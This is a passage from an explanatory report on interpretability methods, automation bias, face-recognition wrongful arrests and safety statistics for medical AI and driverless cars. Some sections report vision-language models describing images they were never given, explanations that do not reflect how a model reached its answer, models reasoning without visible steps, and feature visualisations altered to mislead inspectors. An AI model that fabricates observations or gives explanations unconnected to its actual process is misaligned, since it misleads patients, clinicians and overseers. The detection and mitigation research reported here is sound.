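People had found such maps persuasive. In the original Grad-CAM study, 54 participants saw Guided Grad-CAM maps from two networks that had both given the right answer. On average, they correctly rated the more accurate network as more reliable. But the networks had different designs, and this alone may have made their maps look different. The ratings therefore don't show that the maps described what either network had learned.

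Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed problems with this test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because two random maps are never alike. In some networks, such as ResNet-34, connections that skip layers also carry much of the signal past the randomised layer, so the outputs stay similar and a faithful map should too. When the researchers tested the maps by covering parts of the image instead, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients.

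*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation marked the right object and passed the weight test, so whether a method passes depends partly on the task. Maps that barely change when all the weights are randomised still can't show what a network has learned, but passing this test alone isn't a reason to trust a method.

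Researchers have repaired some of the methods that failed. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares each pixel's contribution across all categories and removes pixels that don't favour the chosen category. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods* reports that maps from a network trained to mask images passed both the weight test and the retraining test.

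### Pictures made to show what a neuron detects

A heatmap doesn't show what the neurons behind it respond to. To find that out, researchers often use feature visualisations, artificial pictures like the one that maximised a curve neuron's activation. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that such pictures can be made to mislead.

Researchers added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images generated during feature visualisation. The altered "feather" neuron still responded to feathers in photographs, but it responded to doughnuts in the artificial images, so its visualisation showed a doughnut. They could make the visualisations of last-layer neurons show almost anything, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Another method made the visualisations of all 512 neurons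 in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

A company with something to hide could therefore deceive an inspector who relied on these pictures, though Geirhos and colleagues consider this unlikely. They also found a problem in the ordinary InceptionV1. If the visualisation for "cat" shows what the network detects in cats, it should produce activations similar to those from cat photographs. But in the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were about as similar to those from photographs of other things, such as aeroplanes or pizzas, as to those from cat photographs.

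Geirhos and colleagues proved that feature visualisations can't guarantee an understanding of a neuron unless one already knows a lot about it. A visualisation shows roughly which image makes a neuron respond most strongly, and two neurons can share that image but respond differently to almost all others. The proof rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible network, but visualisations may still be informative for many real ones. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to form ideas and then testing those ideas in other ways, as the work on curve detectors did.

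### Where the evidence is, and what it consists of

Suppose a faithful heatmap for "enlarged heart" marks the heart. The map would look the same whether the network used the heart's width, its brightness, or a pacemaker in front of it. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their map clearly marks a cat but doesn't show why the network answered "tiger cat" in particular.

A heatmap marks which parts of an image influenced a network's answer, but not which properties of those parts mattered, and people tend to fill that gap themselves. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heatmaps mentioned parts such as legs and tails more often, and colour and background less often, when they explained a network's answers. But if a network relied on the colour of the fur on a leg, a heatmap would mark the leg, and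 many people would probably conclude that the network had detected the leg's shape.

Heatmaps can lead to a real discovery if someone tests the ideas they prompt. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and its heatmaps highlighted faces and hair. They suspected that the network was using gender, so they counted the training photos and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, its accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%, which supported their suspicion.

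*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) tries to show what a network detected in an image as well as where. The method divides a heatmap into separate maps, one for each filter that contributed to the answer, and helps the user see what each filter responds to. A doctor might then see one map for rib edges and another for the outline of the heart. But someone still has to work out what each filter stands for.

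### Models that explain themselves in words

A chatbot can say in words what feature of an image supports its answer, for example that the heart is more than half as wide as the chest. This is much easier to use than a coloured blob on a heatmap. But the model generates the explanation as it does any other text, so even one that is correct about the image may not describe how the model reached its answer.

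In an extreme case, Asadi and colleagues found that chatbots such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described images they had not been given more than 60% of the time. The researchers call these answers mirages. The 200 questions covered 20 subjects and included "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" With the extra instructions that benchmark testers commonly use, most models described the missing image 90% to 100% of the time.

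When Gemini 3 Pro was repeatedly asked to diagnose medical images that didn't exist, it named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. Its diagnoses included heart attacks and skin cancer. In practice, this could happen whenever an upload fails.

The researchers also gave four models the questions from six widely used visual benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 76% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, with the images and 48% without them. The percentage kept overstates how well the models can do without images, because it includes lucky guesses. Random guessing would get about 50% of yes-or-no questions right and 25% of these MMMU-Pro questions, which had four options, though GPT-5.1's 48% is still far above that 25%.

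Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on more than 570,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading chatbots and did more than 10% better than radiologists on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The model had learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written, not how to diagnose patients. The radiologists had no reason to study those patterns. So neither a high score on this benchmark nor a convincing explanation proves that a model used the X-ray.

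The companies have since replaced all the chatbots in that study. GPT-6 Astra did rely on the pictures in the test of implied meaning described earlier, but those answers are hard to guess, and the scores don't measure how often it pointed out that a picture was missing.

### Detecting and reducing mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, attribute mirages to the training objective. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 90% of the time. A model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, whatever the image shows, has an average cross-entropy loss of

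−0.9 × ln 0.9 − 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33

A model that reads the image perfectly has a loss of 0, so using the image can reduce the loss by at most 0.33, compared with 0.69 if "yes" and "no" are equally common. The more predictable the answers are from the text, the less using the image can reduce the loss during training. The training data also contain no examples in which the image is missing and the right response is to say so.

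One response is to detect mirages from a model's internal activity. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of two openly available models. They labelled an answer as a mirage if the model gave much the same answer with and without the image. A classifier that used one layer's activations was right 57% to 75% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. One that used the difference between the activations with and without the image was right 71% to 97% of the time, but the labels came from comparing the same two runs, which makes this result less impressive. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) also tries to catch mirages during use, partly by checking with CLIP whether the image fits the question.

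Ahmed and colleagues instead trained models to decline. They took 3,000 questions and paired each with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind, and an image from a different field. For the last three, the target was a sentence saying that the model could not answer from this image. They applied the method to ten openly available models, some of them more than once with different random numbers. The share of blank or wrong images that led to a mirage fell from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the averages over four training runs were:

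| Image shown | Result counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| From a different field | mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The last row is the price of the method, and it varies a lot. The share of valid images refused ranged from 3.5% to 25% over the four runs, although only the random numbers differed. In one run with another model it reached 44%. (The mirage rates are probably too high both before and after, because human labels confirmed only about 60% of the answers that the automatic judge counted as mirages.)

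The third row matters most for hospitals, where someone is more likely to open another patient's X-ray by mistake than a holiday photo. It is also the hardest case, because the model has to detect that details in the image don't match the question. Training a model just to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images didn't help. Larger models did better without special training, but the largest Qwen model tested, with 72 billion weights, still produced mirages 28% of the time.

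A model that always notices a missing image can still give the wrong reasons for its answer about a real one. Researchers can check for this by changing what the explanation mentions and seeing whether the answer changes, much as in the deletion test for heatmaps. *Saliency-R1* (2026) trained a model with a reward meant to tie its written reasoning to the relevant parts of the image. Compared with the original model, the trained model lost more accuracy when noise was added to the main object and less when noise was added to the background. It therefore relied more on the object, though this doesn't confirm each step of its written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves hardly any steps to check.

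## How operators handle outputs they cannot check

A radiologist might see a probability and a heatmap on the screen, and a detective might see a row of faces with scores. In both cases, right and wrong outputs look alike because the same arithmetic produces them. To tell them apart, the operator has to study the scan or the faces without help, even though the network was meant to save them that work.

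Accepting the output can still be sensible. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the network is right 95% of the time and the operator 85% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. They disagree in (0.95 × 0.15) + (0.05 × 0.85) = 18.5% of cases, and the network is right in 77% of those. An operator who always accepts the network's answer will be right more often than one who never does, but will not correct any of its mistakes. To do better, the operator would need to know which disagreements are in the 23% where the network is wrong, and cannot tell this from the label alone.

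Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, traces the idea to research on aviation.

### When the suggestion is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each image and presented it as the output of a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

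| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the 12 images wrong. But the table compares wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with unaided reading, so part of each gap may be there because correct suggestions helped. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than real systems make, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong advice can sway radiologists at every level, but it did not measure how often this happens in a clinic.

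*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include unaided readings. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience protected readers more here than in the mammography experiment, though nine readers are too few to estimate how much more.

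A missing mark can also mislead readers. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked without it, and 39% when they worked with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

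Doctors follow people in this way too. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when it supposedly came from a human expert as when it supposedly came from a machine. But a doctor can ask a colleague for reasons and judge whether they are sound.

Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to keep its errors from misleading them. In a recent trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases and could consult a chatbot's suggestions. The researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions that about half of the physicians received for three of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

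All these experiments deliberately included an unusually high number of errors to study them. When an AI is mostly right, doctors can do better with it. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each mammogram in the usual way.

Operators can also reject good advice. In a trial where 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, those who could use GPT-4, a chatbot from 2023, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have gained so little because they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't measure the reason.

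### Whether explanations protect against bad advice

An operator who could see what a network relied on might notice when it was relying on the wrong thing. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

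Participants' baseline accuracy was 73.0% on the first two cases, which came without AI. The next six cases came with predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps. The table shows the change from the baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
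| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the model's heatmaps, which marks bones outside the lungs because bone density is a clue to age. The heatmaps should have made the bias easy to spot, since they correctly showed that the model used a shortcut unrelated to pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the model.

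With the biased model, the heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have done nothing or recovered part of the lost accuracy. The participants were younger than average and answered a web survey, so doctors with real patients might look more carefully or have less time to look.

Other studies also suggest that explanations are better at increasing trust than at preventing errors. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of medical images. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations helped protect people from wrong outputs. Two found that they did, two found that they made matters worse, one found no effect,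 and one had mixed results. The evidence is also weak, since 33 of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The last gain was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that surgeons changed after seeing the heatmaps went from right to wrong. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis with 28 clinicians, increasingly detailed explanations reduced accuracy. When 45 emergency physicians used a COVID-19 network with Grad-CAM heatmaps in their daily work, they changed none of their diagnoses.

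Examples have done better than heatmaps. Sixteen readers who saw similar past cases improved from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another study, seeing evidence both for and against a diagnosis made ten clinicians more accurate, and their trust depended more on whether the AI was right. Ud Din and colleagues think such formats work because people have to compare alternatives instead of only looking at a highlighted region. A radiologist can also check an old case without knowing anything about the network. However, both studies were small, and the gain of two percentage points in the first was modest.

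Explanations also helped in a much larger experiment with text. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, asked 4,302 people online whether excerpts from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. Explanations improved their performance, especially when the AI's confidence was high or their own was low. They also made people more likely to correct a wrong first impression, even when the AI's prediction was wrong too. But these participants could check the explanation against the excerpt, which is harder to do when the explanation is a coloured patch on an X-ray.

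### Skill without the machine

An operator who relies on a network for long enough may become worse at noticing its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible polyps on the live video. In a trial with 685 patients, such a system raised the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

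In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without the AI after it had become routine. According to Sánchez, the 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

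The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors to AI at random, so other explanations remain possible. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the season may have made a difference. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled, and inattention is easier to reverse. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also urges caution about the result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes the evidence on long-term effects as scarce and points out that studies outside trials have questioned whether the AI improves detection.

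### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people review the candidates from an investigative face search, using real Australian passport photos. The software searched a database of more than a million photos for the eight faces most similar to an applicant's. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not in the list.

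| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Always answering "not there" would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport officers did, but would never have caught a fraud. The officers used this software in their daily work and checked an average of 60 lists a day, but those with more years in the job did no better. An earlier study, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), found that officers wrongly accepted 14% of photos that showed someone other than the person in front of them.

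The software makes the operator's task harder because it picks the most similar strangers out of a million people. Newer software ranks faces more accurately, so the right person is more likely to be on the list. But when that person isn't in the database, better software and a larger database should produce more convincing lookalikes.

Unlike in the test, an officer in normal work hardly ever sees a list with a true match, because only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, by one estimate. People tend to overlook rare cases, so White and colleagues suspect that performance in real work is worse. They recommend choosing staff by testing them, because individual scores among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* follows this up by studying which staff should do the task.

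### Three arrests in the United States

Jalil Richardson's case began in April 2025, when a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he had met in a supermarket car park. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, the buyer learned that the car was stolen and went to the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. Investigators ran the seller's image from surveillance footage through face recognition software, which returned Richardson as an "85 percent match". As explained earlier, such a score is not the probability that two photos show the same person. Investigators also showed the buyer and his brother a photo line-up.

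Police arrested Richardson even though he lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work when the sale took place. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. By then he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office replied that face recognition is one of many tools its detectives use, and that it would be wrong to assume the technology was the deciding factor in the arrest. But Reason found no investigative step besides the face recognition search and the line-up.

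The same office had also run the search that led police to Robert Dillon. In 2023, police in neighbouring Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had allegedly tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's. An investigator at the sheriff's office ran grainy surveillance images through facial recognition software, which returned Dillon's photo. Dillon said he had been more than 300 miles away. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that the match was the main evidence police used against this alibi. They arrested Dillon, who was later cleared. On 10 June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the Jacksonville Beach police and others on his behalf.

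Sheriff T.K. Waters commented on Dillon's case in 2025. If a detective offered a face recognition hit as the only grounds for an arrest, Waters said, "I would probably kick you out of my office". He said this before Richardson's arrest, so his understanding of the problem did not prevent the next case.

Angela Lipps of Tennessee became a suspect when face recognition software linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Police arrested her at gunpoint while she was looking after four grandchildren. Lungu and Johnson of the University of Virginia write in *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* that she spent five months in jail and was released on 24 December 2025. Their account includes no reply from the police. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts her time in jail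 at nearly six months and adds that she lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills.

Nobody knows how common such arrests are. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented cases in the United States as of March 2026. In June 2026, CBS News reported "over a dozen" in recent years, and Reason cited an ACLU count of at least 15 people arrested since 2019. New cases in those three months probably don't explain the whole difference, so the organisations may also be counting differently. Each count includes only cases in which someone discovered both the mistake and the software's role. The counts also don't give an error rate. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests that resulted from face recognition in their first five years of using it, and nobody knows how many were mistakes.

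### How a lookalike taints a photo line-up

A line-up is supposed to provide evidence separate from whatever made the person a suspect. A witness looks at a photo of the suspect among photos of people known to be innocent, called fillers. An innocent person who became a suspect for a reason other than appearance, such as owning the getaway car, has no particular reason to resemble the culprit, so a witness who picks out the suspect gives the police new information.

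A face search removes that safeguard, because it picks candidates for their resemblance to the culprit. As the ACLU points out in its lawsuit for Dillon, police then choose fillers who resemble the candidate, not the culprit. The candidate may easily be the closest match to the witness's memory, so even an honest and careful witness may pick an innocent candidate.

Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. In the earlier example of a search through 12 million faces, a match had a 4% chance of being right. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent suspect only 10% of the time, a positive identification multiplies the odds of guilt by 60/10 = 6, raising the chance from 4% to 20%. But if the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, the odds are multiplied by only 60/50 = 1.2, and the chance rises to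 about 5%. A detective who treats the line-up as independent confirmation would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence. A second witness doesn't solve the problem, because the candidate looks like the culprit to both.

The Federation of American Scientists reports cases in which police made suggestive remarks that prompted witnesses to confirm the software's result. It also argues that having a person check each match isn't enough, because the software is often more accurate than people and makes its mistakes on images that people also find difficult. An alibi or a time card is a better check because it doesn't depend on what anyone looks like.

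### Changing what operators see, and when

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023) that the team wanted to find ways to present AI output that encourage radiologists to stay critical. Showing similar cases and showing evidence for and against a diagnosis, both described above, are two such attempts. Another is to have operators record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

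*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes a study in which radiology residents first rated mammograms alone, then saw the AI's output and could revise their ratings. Their reasons for changing a rating were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI drew attention to, trusting the AI more than their own judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence in a rating, the main reason was greater trust in the AI.

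Recording a doctor's first judgement therefore lets a hospital see when the AI's output has changed the doctor's mind, and ask why, but it doesn't stop the doctor from deferring to the AI. Since the residents all judged first, the study also can't show whether this order leads to fewer mistakes than showing the AI's output from the start.

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, participants compared pairs of faces that were labelled as the same person, different people or unresolved, as if a passport gate had already checked them. Some of the labels were wrong. When the label was "unresolved", participants were right about 74% to 88% of matching pairs and 40% to 69% of mismatched ones, depending on the experiment. They generally did worse when the label was wrong, which suggests that a border officer should compare the faces before seeing the gate's decision.

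## Using test results and confidence limits in place of understanding

An operator who can't tell whether a particular output is right can still find out how often such outputs are right and how acting on them affects people. Researchers can use the network on many cases and count the results without examining its inner workings.

### A trial with 106,000 women

The best evidence of this kind for a recognition network comes from MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial mentioned earlier. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its latest results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to an AI group or a control group. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software sent each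 examination to either one radiologist or two, and helped them detect suspicious areas. After a few exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the control group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier analyses found 29% more cancers in the AI group and 44% less reading work for radiologists. Sending every examination to a single reader would have cut the work by 50%, so most examinations must have had only one reader.

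Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some tumours grow too slowly to do harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last round. Some of these are tumours that the readers missed, and others grew quickly after the screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
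|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of these cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI, a ratio of 1.20. The whole interval lies below 1.20, so they could conclude that the AI procedure was no worse by their standard. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ICT&health presents fewer aggressive cancers between screenings as the main conclusion, whereas Gommers and colleagues only describe those counts (such as 75 invasive interval cancers against 89).

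The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Many of the extra cancers may otherwise have been found at the next screening or not at all.

None of these conclusions depends on how the software recognises a tumour. The trial assigned women to the procedures at random, so the groups should have been similar in age, breast density and everything else, including things nobody measured. If the outcomes differ by more than chance can explain, the procedure caused the difference. A shortcut that only identifies the hospital could raise the software's score on stored images, but it could hardly help radiologists find more cancers than were found in a control group from the same screening programme. The trial also tested the radiologists together with the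 software, so its results include the effects of any automation bias.

A particular woman can't learn from the trial whether her all-clear is correct. The trial also can't show which part of the procedure produced the gain, or whether the gain would carry over to a country with different machines and practices. In the United States, for example, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate.

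### Waymo's crash record

Nobody has run a randomised trial of driverless taxis, so the evidence for them comes from comparing crash rates. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis that use neural networks to recognise what their cameras, radar and laser sensors pick up.

Waymo's own published analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

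Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of it. The company must report its crashes to the federal government, it publishes the data behind the comparison, and its researchers have described the methods in peer-reviewed journals. But Waymo chose the adjustments. For example, it raised the human injury rate because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

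The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, independently analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. For police-reportable crashes, the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles, because companies are required to report only their crashes, not their mileage.

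Critics also question the comparison. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Low-speed crashes tend to be less severe. The human average may also include drivers who are drunk, tired or in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who think the figures mostly show the benefits of automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to a study done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models with human drivers. That makes old cars an unlikely explanation for most of the difference.

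The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is therefore strong, but the company's comparison leaves out freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

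The ban is consistent with the 82% figure. The incidents happened on a kind of road that the figure doesn't cover, and they wouldn't have counted as crashes anyway, because they caused no collisions or injuries. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that such summary figures can give too little weight to unusual cases and minor incidents, according to Infobae.

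### How much driving it takes to rule out a rare failure

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n

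If a network makes no serious errors on n test scans, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is at most about 3/n. After 3,000 scans with no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000.

American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles. To show that a driverless car stays below one, a company would need

3 / (1 per 100 million miles) = 300 million miles

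without a single death. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 and had not driven that far by June 2026.

In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Waymo's analysis counts crashes regardless of fault, so this death counts. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the distance needed rises to roughly 470 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to judge deaths separately.

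The trials also have to be independent, and trials of cars that run the same software are not. The three cars that entered the closure near Burlingame probably made the same mistake for the same reason. Similarly, a thousand cars that pass the same easy junction every day add many miles to the record but little information about how they would handle a burst water main.

### Updates and new settings

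The formula also assumes that every trial tests the same system under the same conditions, but an update changes the system. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from its past miles.

One Waymo recall concerned cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on too early, as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, describes. The recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. If the August release introduced the fault, the miles driven before it were no evidence of how the cars would behave near a school bus afterwards.

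If a company counts only the miles since its last update, it has very few to count. After 20 million miles without a death, the upper limit is still 15 deaths per 100 million miles, more than ten times the human rate. Waymo answers that safety researchers commonly pool different versions of a technology, and that it tests every release before using it. Pooling is reasonable if updates usually make small improvements, but confidence in a new release then depends mainly on its pre-release tests and only indirectly on the 271 million miles.

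A small change can matter in medicine too, as the retrained copies of the eye disease network showed.

Moving a network to a new setting weakens the evidence from earlier tests even if the software stays the same, as happened with the pneumonia networks that failed at new hospitals. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of prostate cancer networks that used 5,478 MRI examinations from 13 European centres. When researchers tested networks on images from another manufacturer's scanners or images made with a different protocol, the AUC fell by 0.05 on average. That loss is modest, but a hospital can't know in advance whether its own will be smaller or larger.

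### Confidence that matches the error rate

Trial results and crash rates describe a system's average performance. An operator would also like to know how far to trust the output on the screen, and for that the network's stated confidence needs to be calibrated. Among all the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% should be right. To check this, a trainer groups test cases by confidence and compares each group with its actual results:

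| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 (90%) | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 195 (65%) | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 50 (50%) | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is (0.6 × 0.05) + (0.3 × 0.10) + (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.065. This network is overconfident in every group.

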